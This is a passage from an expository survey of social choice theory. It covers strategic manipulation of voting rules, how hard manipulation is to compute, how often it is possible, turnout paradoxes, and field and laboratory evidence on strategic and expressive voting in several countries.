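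Plurality fails even with such voters. Suppose a voter ranks the options c, a, b and thinks that each other voter is equally likely to rank them a, b, c or b, a, c. Then c has no chance of winning, and a and b are equally likely to win. Voting for a instead of c raises the voter's expected utility by an amount of order 1/√n, roughly the chance that a and b tie.

Leung and colleagues change the count so that this lie is pointless. Voters submit full rankings. The officials count first choices and eliminate every option that trails the leader by more than a margin somewhat larger than √n. They then transfer the eliminated options' ballots, recount, and repeat until no more options drop out. Plurality decides among the options that remain. In the example, a and b both survive and c drops out, so the honest ballot counts for a anyway.

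Because the voter's beliefs are coarse, one ballot has almost no chance of changing which options are eliminated. Suppose there are a million voters, beliefs come in steps of one percentage point, and the elimination margin is 4,000 votes. If the voter thinks two options equally popular, chance will typically separate them by 1,000 votes or fewer, well within the margin. If the voter thinks them unequal, the expected gap is at least 10,000 votes, far more than the margin. The survivors are therefore options that the voter thinks exactly equal in first choices, and among equals a plurality vote for one's favourite is best. A tiny incentive to lie remains. Leung and colleagues remove it by using, with a very small probability, another rule under which lying always leaves the voter worse off.

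For any fixed margin, there is some belief under which an option is right at the edge, where one ballot might save it, and McLennan's condition applies to that belief. Under coarse beliefs, no option is that close to the edge. Honest voting is best under each coarse belief, so it is also best for a voter who is unsure which of several coarse beliefs is right.

The guarantee needs many voters. With a thousand, one percentage point is only ten votes, and random variation can easily be larger than that. If people think in finer steps, the electorate has to be larger. The rule also isn't monotone, which means that moving an option up on a ballot can make it lose by changing which options are eliminated. Leung and colleagues suggest that their rules resemble real ones closely enough to help explain why misreporting might be uncommon. But ordinary instant runoff, which eliminates only the last-placed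 option in each round, doesn't meet their standard.

One can also assume that voters ignore small gains. Birrell and Pass showed in 2011 that, with n voters, good rules are possible if voters ignore gains of order 1/n. If they ignore only gains much smaller than 1/n², the impossibility returns.

### Finding the ballot

A voter who knows every other ballot must still find a false ballot that brings a better result. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed that this difficulty could protect a voting rule. The rule might be manipulable in principle but so hard to manipulate in practice that voters give up and vote truthfully. The three researchers measured difficulty by the computation required. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving all its cases would also give a fast method for a large class of famous problems, which nobody expects to find.

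Most common rules offer no such defence against a single informed voter. Meir describes a greedy method for electing a chosen option, p. The voter puts p first, then fills each next place with any unranked option that can go there without stopping p from winning. If no option can, the voter gives up. Voter 3 can use this method to elect a. The others' ballots give b 6 points, a 4, c 2 and d 0, and putting a first takes it to 7. In second place b would reach 8, so c goes there and reaches 4. In third place b would draw level with a at 7, so d goes there and b goes last. The result is the familiar a, c, d, b. With ten options, the method needs at most 45 checks instead of a search through millions of possible ballots.

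Under a rule that awards points by place, the method always finds a successful ballot if one exists. Suppose it gets stuck at fifth place because every unranked option would defeat p there. On any ballot, the highest of these options is fifth or higher, since only the four options already ranked can stand above it. It therefore gets at least as many points as it would in fifth place, which is enough to defeat p. So no ballot can succeed.

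The greedy method also works for several rules that compare options in pairs. The known exceptions among common rules are instant runoff and ranked pairs. Ranked pairs accepts majority verdicts from the largest margin downwards and skips any that would complete a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues list both rules as NP-hard to manipulate, even for a voter who knows all the other votes. Under instant runoff, a change low on the ballot can alter the order of elimination and so help or harm p in ways that simple addition doesn't capture.

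Missing information makes manipulation computationally hard under more voting rules. Deciding whether a dominating lie exists under Borda's rule becomes NP-hard when as few as four comparisons are missing from each of the other voters' ballots, although it stays easy under plurality. With one comparison missing from each of twenty ballots, the voter faces more than a million possible profiles. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) reports that, for groups of manipulators too, several rules that are easy with complete information become intractable when a few comparisons are missing. How much the gaps matter depends on the manipulators' aim. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) distinguishes between seeking a ballot that elects their option in at least one possible profile and seeking one that does so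 in all of them.

Worst-case hardness nevertheless protects elections very little. It concerns what happens as the number of options grows, and with five options there are only 120 ballots to try. It also guarantees only that some cases are hard, and an ordinary election may be an easy one. *The Geometry of Manipulation* proves that hardness cannot completely prevent voters from finding manipulations under neutral rules, which treat all options alike. If there are at least four options and the rule is not close to a dictatorship, randomly shuffling four neighbouring options on a random voter's ballot in a random profile benefits that voter with a probability that shrinks only polynomially as the numbers of voters and options grow. A voter with a computer could therefore look for a gain by trying such shuffles.

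That argument has weaknesses too. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, note that the argument assumes random rankings and that a few voters might have all the opportunities to manipulate, leaving most with none to find. Computational difficulty is also an odd measure of how hard a task is for people. A computer can do forty-five checks almost instantly, but most voters wouldn't do that many by hand, which is one reason they may prefer rules of thumb.

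### How often the opportunity arises

Friedgut and colleagues studied how rare manipulable profiles can be, assuming that every profile is equally likely. They defined a voter's manipulation power as the chance that a random false ballot benefits that voter in a random profile. Their result depends on ε, the share of profiles whose winner would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship or a two-option rule. With three options, the voters' manipulation powers add up to at least a constant times ε⁶, or a constant times ε² if the rule is neutral. For a given ε, this lower bound doesn't shrink as the electorate grows, so with n voters, at least one has a manipulation power of order 1/n or more.

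Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extended this to any number of options k, without assuming neutrality. They showed that the share of manipulable profiles is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

With ten voters, three options and ε = 0.1, Mossel and Rácz's lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles is about one in 10²⁰⁰. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem gives a higher bound of about one in 60 million, because there are about 60 million possible profiles and at least one must be manipulable. The new bound becomes the higher of the two only at around 400 voters. Mossel and Rácz didn't try to make it tight, because they wanted to show that no reasonable rule can make manipulable profiles exponentially rare.

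Polynomially rare events can still be very rare. Under plurality, the chance of a near-tie among n voters is about 1/√n, because random rankings typically separate the leaders by around √n votes. This margin also explains how large a coalition must be. Meir reports that, under most common rules, groups of about √n voters (on the order of a thousand in an electorate of a million) can decide the winner in almost every random profile, while much smaller groups seldom matter.

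Real electorates usually lean one way. With a 51–49 lean among a million voters, about 20,000 supporters of a third candidate would have to switch to the runner-up to overturn the result, and they would have to know that enough others were switching. A committee member doesn't need thousands of others to switch and can more easily learn how colleagues will vote.

### Gains from imperfect information

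To avoid assuming random rankings, the political scientists Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki took the preferences of about 220,000 voters from 160 election surveys. They calculated how much each voter could expect to gain from their best ballot compared with an honest one, varying how precisely voters could predict the result and how many of the others voted strategically. They summarise the study in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*, a post on the *Journal of Politics* blog.

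With fairly precise beliefs and little strategic voting by others, the average gain from voting strategically was about five times as large under plurality as under instant runoff. The gap widened as beliefs became vaguer and strategic voting more common. Under plurality, a supporter of a hopeless candidate gains by switching to a contender. Under instant runoff, that supporter can rank the candidates sincerely and the ballot will still transfer. But a voter can gain by ranking their second choice first if their favourite would reach the final round and lose it, while their second choice would win it. Some of Palin's supporters were in this position in Alaska's August 2022 election, and enough of them together could have elected Begich instead of Peltola by ranking him first.

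When voters had precise beliefs and everyone else voted honestly, more voters could gain by voting strategically under instant runoff than under plurality, though they gained less. The order of the rules may therefore reverse depending on whether they are ranked by the number of voters who could gain or by the size of the gains. The opportunities to gain tended to disappear when beliefs were vaguer or others also voted strategically. These results do not show how many voters act on such incentives.

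*The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an instant runoff voting* reports simulations in which a single ballot has similar chances of being decisive under the two systems. This can be consistent with the earlier result, because a voter whose honest ballot decides the election for their preferred finalist has nothing to gain by lying. Laiho (2026), in *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*, reviewed the measures of manipulability and found that they rest on different assumptions and yield no agreed ranking of voting rules.

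None of these estimates shows whether a voter could learn to exploit polls. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested this in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* with neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. They trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes to each act as one voter in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six options, under eight voting rules. Each network received its voter's utilities and one kind of poll result, then chose a ranking to submit. All the other voters voted honestly. They compared the networks' average gain with that of an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot.

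With two of the three models that generated preferences, large enough networks gained under all eight rules from knowing only which option would win each head-to-head contest. Also knowing the sizes of the majorities added little, except under Borda's rule and Black's, which uses Borda's points when there is no Condorcet winner. First-choice totals, which polls usually report, helped under plurality but hardly at all under the other rules when there were six options.

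Borda's rule was highly manipulable, even by small networks. Instant runoff was hard to manipulate with limited information, although the ideal manipulator did well against it. Overall, the most resistant rules were Minimax, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, which discards the weakest majority in each cycle and elects whichever option is then unbeaten. When voters and options were placed at random points on a plane, even the best networks did not gain by manipulating either rule. As the number of options rose from three to six, the networks achieved a smaller share of the ideal manipulator's gain.

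Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates options with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of options can grow, yet networks learned to profit from manipulating it under two of the three models. Under instant runoff, networks that knew only who would win an honest election achieved 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal gain, even though under most rules a voter with only that knowledge cannot lie without risk. The networks accepted losses in some elections in exchange for larger gains in others.

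The networks were trained on thousands of elections from the same source as the test elections, so they learned how likely each possible set of ballots was. A person who votes in a committee a few times a year, among colleagues whose preferences change with the question, has far less evidence from which to learn those odds.

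## Voting to change the result and voting for other reasons

In the theory of manipulation, a voter gains only by changing who wins. Yet millions of people vote in elections that their own ballots have almost no chance of deciding, and many support candidates who are sure to lose. These voters either misjudge their influence or want something from voting other than a change in the result.

### The calculus of voting

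Political scientists usually write the decision to vote as

R = pB − C + D.

In the equation R = pB − C + D, R is a person's net reward from voting instead of staying at home, so the person votes if R is positive. B is how much more the person values a win for their preferred candidate than a win for the rival, and p is the probability that the person is pivotal, meaning that their ballot changes the result. C is the cost of voting, such as the journey, the queue and the time spent reading about the candidates. D is whatever the person values about voting regardless of the result. R, p, B and C go back to Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), and William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added D in 1968 to represent a sense of civic duty.

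Instrumental voting means voting only to affect the result, so D is zero. An instrumental voter need not be selfish, because B can include other people's welfare.

Suppose there are two candidates and n other voters, where n is even. One more ballot then changes the result only if the others tie. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest, the chance of a tie is

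p = n! / ((n/2)!² 2ⁿ) ≈ √(2/πn).

With a million other voters, each equally likely to vote for either of two candidates, the chance of a tie is about 0.0008, or one in 1,250. If each instead votes for the first candidate with probability q, this chance is multiplied by (4q(1 − q))^(n/2), where n is the number of other voters. When q is 0.51, the factor 4q(1 − q) is 0.9996, and its 500,000th power is about 10⁻⁸⁷, so the chance of a tie falls to about 10⁻⁹⁰.

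Real voters don't know q. Someone who thinks q is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55 should put the chance of a tie at about 10/n, or one in 100,000 when n is a million. More generally, the chance is about f(½)/n, where f(½) is the person's probability density at q = ½, an exactly even electorate.

If a coin toss settles ties, a ballot that breaks a tie raises the preferred candidate's chance of winning from a half to one, so it is worth half of B. With p at one in 100,000 and a cost of five dollars, voting is worthwhile only for someone who values the result at more than a million dollars. Hardly anyone stands to gain that much, so without D the calculus predicts that almost nobody votes in a large election. Yet in most national elections at least half of the electorate votes, a contradiction known as the paradox of turnout.

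If everybody stayed at home, a single voter could decide the election, so the theory can't predict that nobody votes. In 1983, Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal found equilibria with substantial turnout when everyone knows everyone else's preferences and costs of voting. In 1985, they assumed instead that voters are unsure of one another's costs, and the high turnout disappeared. In a large electorate, almost the only people who still voted were those who would have voted even with no chance of changing the result.

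Altruism can partly explain why a rational person would vote. As the electorate grows, p falls in proportion to 1/n, but the number of people whom the result affects grows in proportion to n. Suppose someone thinks the better candidate would be worth 50 dollars to each of a million citizens, and cares about other people's gains a tenth as much as their own. B is then about five million dollars and the ballot is worth about 25 dollars, well above the cost of voting. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan made an argument of this kind in 2007. The argument only works if the election might be close, though, and people also vote in places where one party wins by twenty points every time.

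### Duty, expression and group rules

If people value doing their duty (D) at more than five dollars, they will vote however small p is. But a large enough D can account for any turnout, and Duffy and Tavits, in *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, call this explanation theoretically unrewarding. A duty to vote also gives no guidance on whom to vote for.

Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky's *Democracy and Decision* (1993) ties the reward to the choice itself. In expressive voting, people vote for the satisfaction of supporting an option, as spectators cheer for a team without expecting the noise to decide the match. Even a very small satisfaction can affect how someone votes. Suppose that a's victory would be worth 10,000 dollars more to a voter than b's, but the voter would enjoy supporting b. With p at one in 100,000 and a coin toss for ties, voting for a brings an expected gain of five cents,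 which is outweighed if the pleasure of supporting b is worth more than that.

People who vote expressively don't always vote for the result they want. Someone may vote for a belligerent candidate out of anger, although they would choose peace if the decision were theirs alone. Strategy-proofness does not prevent this. Majority rule with two options is strategy-proof, but the advantage of an honest ballot may be worth only five cents to this voter, and expressing anger may be worth more. The voter ranks the options one way as results and another way as things to support, and may vote according to the second ranking.

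In another line of work, voters still care about the result, but they consider what their group should do rather than the effect of their own vote. Bernhardt, Krasa and Squintani (2023), in *Political Competition and Strategic Voting in Multi-Candidate Elections*, trace this approach to John Harsanyi, who in 1977 described voters who follow whatever rule would be best for society if all such voters followed it. Harsanyi took the votes for the inferior candidate as fixed, while Timothy Feddersen and Alvaro Sandroni (2006) let supporters of both candidates choose rules. Each of their "ethical voters" asks how high the cost of voting should be before supporters of that side may stay at home, then follows the answer because doing so brings satisfaction or because free-riding brings guilt.

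A group of voters can gain from following a shared rule about voting even when no member would gain from voting alone. Suppose a candidate has 100,000 supporters, each of whom values victory at 100 dollars, and that raising their turnout by ten points, or 10,000 votes, raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The group gains two million dollars in expectation, and the 10,000 trips to the polls, at five dollars each, cost 50,000 dollars. A single supporter's vote would also cost five dollars, but would bring that supporter an average gain of only a fifth of a cent.

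Ethical-voter models still include a D, because they assume that people benefit from obeying the rule. But they derive who should vote and when, instead of choosing D to fit the observed turnout. They predict, for instance, higher turnout when the stakes are higher or when extra votes are more likely to change the result.

### Rational irrationality

Downs also used the calculus to explain why voters know so little. Someone whose ballot will almost certainly change nothing gains almost nothing by studying the issues. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters' errors about economics tend in the same direction, so they do not cancel out in a large electorate as errors from mere ignorance might. He thinks this happens because people enjoy holding some beliefs more than others, and a mistaken belief about trade policy does the believer almost no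 harm, since one ballot does not set trade policy. People therefore check their beliefs about their own jobs more carefully than their beliefs about tariffs. Caplan calls this rational irrationality.

Stephen Bennett and Jeffrey Friedman argued in 2008 that choosing to stay uninformed is self-contradictory, because nobody can know what information is worth before having it. Bryan Caplan replied that a student can estimate the value of a doctorate without earning one.

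Paulson (2024), in *The very idea of rational irrationality*, offers a subtler objection, based on Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if tonight you intend to drink a sickening toxin tomorrow. You don't have to drink it to be paid, but you can hardly form the intention while knowing that you'll have no reason to carry it out. Paulson argues that believing a policy to be best commits a person to it, as intending to drink commits a person to drinking. On this view, a voter who saw that the belief was merely pleasant could not rationally keep it.

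*Rational irrationality* (Manor 2025, in *Rationality and Society*) replied that voters can't enact policies, whereas the person in the puzzle can drink the toxin, so voters' beliefs commit them to much less. Voters also don't contradict anything obvious to them, because seeing the harm in a trade policy takes study that Caplan's voters don't do. This reply seems right about coherence, but it leaves open whether voters actually respond to how little their errors harm them or are simply mistaken. The theorems about voting apply in both cases, since they take a voter's ranking as given, even if it rests on false beliefs about what the candidates would do.

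### Tests of turnout

Election results don't show what voters think p, the probability that their vote will be decisive, is, so Duffy and Tavits ran a small election in the laboratory and asked the players. Two teams of ten students played twenty rounds. In each round a player could buy a token for 18 cents, and every member of the team with more tokens received a dollar. The experimenters announced beforehand which team would win a tie, and they avoided words like "vote" so that a sense of civic duty wouldn't influence the players.

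The game has an equilibrium that a short argument finds. Suppose each member of the team that loses ties buys with probability q, and each member of the other team buys with probability 1 − q. A member of the first team is decisive if the nine team-mates buy exactly as many tokens as the ten opponents. That happens when the number of team-mates who buy and the number of opponents who don't buy add up to ten. Each of these nineteen people adds one to the sum with probability q, so the chance of being decisive is

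92,378 × q¹⁰ (1 − q)⁹,

where 92,378 is the number of ways to choose ten people from nineteen. Players are willing to leave the decision to chance only if this equals the cost, 0.18, which makes q about 0.51 or 0.54. About half of the players should buy in either case.

In the sessions that asked for beliefs, 47 per cent of decisions were to buy, close to the prediction. Individual decisions fitted the theory much less well. Players put the chance of being decisive at 0.33 on average, when the true frequency was 0.149, and the gap narrowed with experience but did not close in most sessions. A player should buy whenever that chance exceeds 0.18. Of those who put it higher, 52 per cent bought, but so did 40 per cent of those who put it lower. These mistakes cost the players little, since they earned about as much as perfect equilibrium play would have given them. *An experimental test of the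 pivotal voter model* (Labbé St-Vincent, 2013) used a different design and again found that beliefs about being decisive affected turnout, and that the overestimates did not completely disappear.

Overestimates of this size do not resolve the paradox. Someone who values the result at 1,000 dollars and for whom voting costs five dollars must think p is at least one in a hundred for voting to be worthwhile. If p is really one in 100,000, that person overestimates it by a factor of a thousand, whereas the students overestimated it by a factor of about two.

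Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, tested three predictions of the instrumental model in the laboratory, and all three held. Turnout fell as the electorate grew, was higher in contests that players expected to be close, and was higher among supporters of the less popular option, because members of a majority can more safely leave voting to others. Turnout was below the equilibrium prediction in small electorates and above it in large ones. Levine and Palfrey explain this with a model in which players make mistakes more often when mistakes reduce their payoff less.

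Not every experiment has found an advantage for the less popular side. *What Makes Voters Turn Out* (Agranov, Goeree and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which people were more likely to vote the larger the lead they expected for their own side, and polls raised turnout among the expected majority. Instrumental voters should do the opposite. People may enjoy supporting a likely winner, which would make this an expressive motive too.

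The most demanding test outside the laboratory uses Texas referenda on the sale of alcohol, which are small enough for one ballot to have a real chance of mattering. In *The performance of pivotal-voter models in small-scale elections*, Coate, Conlin and Moro (2008) found that an instrumental model could account for turnout but not for the margins of victory, which were often larger than the model can produce. If one side were expected to win easily, neither side's supporters would have much reason to vote. In equilibrium, supporters of the larger side therefore vote at a lower rate, and the contest is expected to be close. Among 1,000 voters who split evenly on average, chance typically produces a margin of about 30 votes, whereas a 60–40 result is a margin of 200.

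Ethical voters need only a fair chance that their group's extra votes will change the result, even if a tie is unlikely. In *Voter Turnout*, an earlier study of the same kind of referendum, Coate and Conlin (2002) estimated a model of such voters and found that it fit the same data better than two alternatives. A better fit in one set of local votes doesn't establish that Texans reasoned in this way.

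### Strategic voters and misaligned votes

The choice of candidate gives a second test. Voters who fully understood how little their ballots count, and who enjoyed supporting a favourite, would have no reason to avoid minor candidates. Yet most votes go to the leading contenders. This is an objection to Caplan's view that voters know their ballots are insignificant, but a weak one, since many people may like the leading contenders best.

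An instrumental voter in a plurality election with three or more candidates looks only at the ways in which a ballot could matter. Let u_k be the voter's utility if candidate k wins, and T_kl the chance that k and l are in a near-tie for first place, as a share of all such chances. The voter chooses the candidate with the highest value of

Σ_l T_kl (u_k − u_l).

Take a voter for whom a's victory is worth 1, b's 0.5 and c's nothing.

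| Where a near-tie would occur | Value of voting for a | Value of voting for b | Value of voting for c | Best ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b and c 98%, a and b 1%, a and c 1% | 0.015 | 0.485 | −0.5 | b |
| Each pair equally likely | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | a |

This person is a strategic voter in both rows because they choose their ballot for its effect on the result. Their vote is misaligned (cast for someone other than their favourite) only in the first row. Kawai and Watanabe (2010), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, pointed out that researchers had been measuring strategic voting by counting misaligned votes. That count depends on the race as well as on the voters. If all three candidates were level, an entirely strategic electorate might cast no misaligned votes.

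Kawai and Watanabe estimated both quantities from Japanese general elections by comparing places with similar voters in different races. For example, two liberal towns might be in different districts, one conservative and one liberal, with a liberal, a centrist and a conservative candidate running in each district. Sincere voters would vote alike in both towns. Strategic voters in the conservative district may think the liberal has no chance and choose the centrist, while those in the liberal district vote for the liberal. Systematic differences of this kind indicate how many voters are strategic.

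In the published version, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) estimate that 63.4 to 84.9 per cent of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of these strategic voters cast misaligned votes, meaning votes for a candidate other than their favourite. That is about one to four in every hundred voters overall. The estimates are ranges because the model allows several outcomes for the same preferences, depending on what voters expect.

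The same arithmetic that makes turnout puzzling applies to desertion. The values in the table still have to be multiplied by the overall chance of a near-tie, so in a large electorate a few cents' worth of pleasure in supporting a would keep the voter from switching to b. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore carry the idea of group rules over from turnout to the choice of candidate. In their model, a voter who supports a candidate with policy x, in an election won by a candidate with policy x_w, receives

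βv(x) + (1 − β)v(x_w),

where v measures how well a policy suits the voter and β is the weight on expression. Voters desert a favourite only as part of a coalition whose members all expect to do better than if they had voted expressively. One consequence is that a centre-right candidate may gain votes by moving towards a hopeless candidate further right. The move makes her easier for that candidate's supporters to accept and widens the gap between her and the left. If everyone voted expressively, the same move would lose her votes.

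### Germany's two votes

In German federal elections, each voter has two votes, one for a party list and one for a local candidate. Parties win Bundestag seats roughly in proportion to their list votes, so most people do best by giving the list vote to the party they want to gain a seat. Voters choose the local member by plurality, so a vote for a candidate with no chance has no effect on the local result.

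Spenkuch (2013), in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, estimated strategic voting by comparing a party's list votes with the votes for its local candidate. When a party wins 10 per cent of the list votes in a precinct but its candidate has no chance, she would also get about 10 per cent if all the party's supporters were sincere. If all were strategic, she would get nothing. Spenkuch compared precincts within the same district, where voters choose among the same candidates, using the elections of 2005 and 2009. About 35 per cent of voters abandoned a favourite who had no chance of winning.

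Several findings suggest that these voters were trying to affect the result. They tended to move to the candidate of a possible coalition partner, and they deserted their preferred candidate more often when an acceptable alternative was available and in elections that people saw as critical. Spenkuch also tested and rejected the explanation that voters simply enjoyed backing the winner. Without strategic voting, about one district in ten would have elected a different member, though these changes partly offset one another nationally.

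The 35 per cent figure is closer to Kawai and Watanabe's than it looks, because it is a share only of the voters who favour hopeless candidates. If they make up 15 per cent of all voters and 35 per cent of them vote for someone else, about 5 per cent of all voters cast misaligned ballots.

Spenkuch's early estimate treats the electorate as a mixture of voters who are always sincere and voters who are always strategic. *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (Spenkuch 2018) tests the instrumental and expressive theories directly and concludes that neither explains the main features of the data, and that voters don't divide neatly into types. The earlier results already suggested this. If every voter were purely instrumental, hopeless candidates would get no votes, and if every voter were purely expressive, nobody would desert them. Voters also desert more readily when the alternative is more palatable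 and the stakes are higher, which fixed types shouldn't do unless the types themselves weigh one motive against the other. On that reading, 35 per cent is how often desertion was worth it in the German elections of 2005 and 2009, rather than the share of voters who are strategic.

British evidence fits the idea that voters weigh their motives. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a study of the 2010 general election by Paul Abramson and others, in which most voters stayed with their first choice even when they had the strongest incentive to desert it. The share intending to vote for their second choice was 1.4 per cent among voters with the weakest incentive and 27.1 per cent among those with the strongest.

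### Third candidates in France

French parliamentary and departmental elections allow a comparison that doesn't require knowing which candidate each voter prefers. If the first round is indecisive, the top two candidates go through to a second round a week later. A third candidate goes through only with votes from more than 12.5 per cent of registered citizens, or nearly 21 per cent of the votes cast if turnout is 60 per cent. *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2018) compares districts where the third candidate narrowly qualified with districts where the third candidate narrowly missed. Districts this close to the threshold should otherwise be alike, so any difference in the second round should come from the third candidate's presence.

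According to *Expressive voting and its consequences*, a summary from the Institut des politiques publiques, the third candidate's presence raised participation by 7.8 percentage points and took 6.9 points from the top two. Some of the third candidate's supporters would otherwise have abstained. This is hard to reconcile with voting only to change the result, because they presumably had some preference between the other two. An earlier draft, Pons and Tricaud (2017), estimated that 45 to 73 per cent of the third candidate's voters would otherwise have chosen one of the top two.

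These switchers mostly came from the candidate nearest to their own side of politics. In 19.2 per cent of races where the third candidate stood to the left or right of both rivals and had little chance of reaching the top two, their choice defeated the nearer candidate and elected the one they liked least. The defeated candidate would have beaten each of the others head to head. Supporters had seen the first-round results a week before, so they are unlikely to have switched because they didn't know who was ahead.

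The draft explains the pattern with three kinds of voter. Expressive voters always support their favourite. Naive strategic voters follow a group rule about when to switch to their second choice, but the rule leaves out expressive voters. Sophisticated strategic voters allow for both other kinds and switch more readily. The nearest candidate loses when there are too few sophisticated voters to make up for the rest.

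An instrumental voter who cares about later elections could still have a reason to support a candidate who is sure to lose. Bernhardt and colleagues report that Ralph Nader hoped his campaign in 2000 would push the Democrats towards a more progressive agenda, even if it might lose Al Gore the presidency. In their model a hopeless candidate can gain by standing, because both main candidates move their policies in that candidate's direction. The French results show that many voters that Sunday were not trying to help whichever of two likely winners they preferred, but those voters may still have cared about policy.

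### Who deserts, and under which rules

Some groups of voters act strategically more than others. In *Who Votes More Strategically?* (2020), Andrew Eggers and Nick Vivyan used surveys from recent British elections to estimate how much each respondent stood to gain by deserting their favourite party, then compared how groups responded to the same incentive. Simply counting misaligned votes by income would mislead, because poorer voters may live in different constituencies and favour different parties. Older voters responded more than younger ones, and richer voters more than poorer ones, while education made little difference. The groups that vote more therefore also use their votes more effectively, although the gaps by age and income were smaller than the well-known gaps in turnout.

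*Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (2023) found that strategic desertion was no less common in the first round of a runoff than under plurality, and if anything more common. It used surveys of 74,063 people in 51 presidential elections in 20 countries. The result counts against a familiar argument for two-round presidential elections, that voters can choose the candidate they like best in the first round and vote strategically in the second. The *International Political Science Review* published the study in December 2025.

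This is surprising because the strategic decision is harder with two rounds and many candidates, as Plutowski, Weitz-Shapiro and Winters observe in *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections*. One possible explanation is that people dislike wasting a vote whether or not the rule would waste it. *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory* reports that voters concentrated on a few candidates about as much under a runoff as under plurality, even though honest voting was an equilibrium only under the runoff. It also reports that the urge to coordinate was partly irrational.

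Election returns from Brazil suggest the opposite. Thomas Fujiwara compared cities on either side of a population threshold that determines the rule for electing mayors, and found that voters abandoned third-placed candidates more under plurality than under a runoff. Both designs have weaknesses, because a voting rule can change which candidates stand, as Pons and Tricaud note about comparisons at population thresholds, and the presidential study relies on people's reports of their own votes.

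*From strategic voters to strategic options* (2026) criticises research on plurality elections for concentrating on voters with three options, although a strategic voter's favourite may be outside the three leading contenders. Such a voter could switch to any of several contenders, so a count designed for three-way races may miss some of this switching.

### Preferences that nobody observes

A ballot records a voter's choice but not the reason for it. Spenkuch cites a proof by Arianna Degan and Antonio Merlo that, for any single round of votes, some set of preferences would make every vote sincere, since anyone who voted for b can be assumed to like b best. Contradicting that assumption takes at least two votes from the same person. Every estimate of strategic voting therefore needs a proxy for voters' preferences, and any proxy can be wrong.

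| Evidence | Stand-in for true preferences | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | What respondents say they prefer | Some claim to have voted for the winner; others adjust the stated favourite to match the vote |
| Kawai and Watanabe | Preferences predicted from a town's demographic make-up | Similar-looking towns may want different things, and voters in one district may hold different expectations |
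| Spenkuch | The party list vote | The list vote may itself be strategic |
| Pons and Tricaud | The candidates' places from left to right | Some voters may not rank candidates that way |

In Germany, a party needs 5 per cent of the list votes to be sure of its proportional share of seats, so a Christian Democrat may give a list vote to the smaller Free Democrats to help a coalition partner reach the threshold. If that person then votes for the Christian Democratic candidate, comparing the two votes would wrongly class them as a Free Democrat who deserted a hopeless candidate. They actually voted strategically on the list and sincerely for the candidate. To avoid this problem, Spenkuch defines a voter's preference as the party they want to gain the next seat, whatever their deeper loyalty. That makes the estimate consistent, but it means that a misaligned vote can be a vote for the party the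 person likes best.

Surveys that ask people directly generally put misaligned votes between 3 and 17 per cent, but the estimates depend heavily on how the questions are asked. Spenkuch cites work by Michael Alvarez and Jonathan Nagler in which estimates varied by up to a factor of seven with the survey's design. The two errors in the table also bias the estimates in opposite directions. Falsely claiming a vote for the winner adds misaligned votes that nobody cast, and bringing the stated favourite into line with the vote hides real ones.

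In one German by-election, a party could gain a seat by receiving fewer votes, so its strategic supporters had reason to vote for someone else. Spenkuch compared that district with others and concluded that at least 8 or 9 per cent of voters there had not voted sincerely. The share of strategic voters could be higher, because some may have had no reason to change their ballots.

The total number of strategic voters is harder to estimate than the number of misaligned votes. When a voter's favourite candidate is one of the two leaders, instrumental and expressive voters vote the same way, and most voters in most elections are in that position. Kawai and Watanabe's estimate that 63 to 85 per cent of Japanese voters were strategic depends on their model's predictions of how those voters would have voted in a different race.

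## Expecting what others will do and learning from being decisive

A voter who abandons a favourite candidate who seems unable to win is acting on a guess about how others will vote. The voter is individually rational if their ballot is the best one given that guess, even if the guess is poor. In equilibrium, all voters' guesses must also be correct, including their guesses about voters who are themselves guessing about others.

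Voters can correctly guess how others will vote and still elect a terrible option. Meir gives an example of a Nash equilibrium in which everyone votes for the option that everyone ranks last. Suppose five people all prefer a to b and all vote for b. If one of them switched to a, b would still win by four votes to one, so no one gains by switching. A four-to-one vote for b would also be an equilibrium, but a three-to-two vote would not, because any of b's three voters could elect a by switching.

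No real committee is likely to elect b this way, and Meir reviews several ways theorists have tried to exclude such cases. One is to suppose that each ballot has a small chance of going uncounted. Every voter then has a slight chance of being pivotal, and nobody votes for the option they like least. Another is to suppose that people who can't affect the result slightly prefer to be honest. In simulations of plurality elections, this assumption typically cut the number of equilibria from millions to fewer than five, although some elections had no equilibrium left. A stricter approach is to require a strong equilibrium, in which no group of voters could change their ballots together so that every member gained. The five voters are not in one, because they would all gain by switching together to a. Under plurality with an odd number of voters, a strong equilibrium exists exactly when there is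 a Condorcet winner, which then wins.

### A divided majority

With three options, a vote for one's second choice can be sensible, and whether it is depends on what the voter expects of the others. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, made those expectations part of the equilibrium itself. Their conditions form a loop:

1. Voters share beliefs about which pairs of candidates are likely to be in a near-tie for first place.
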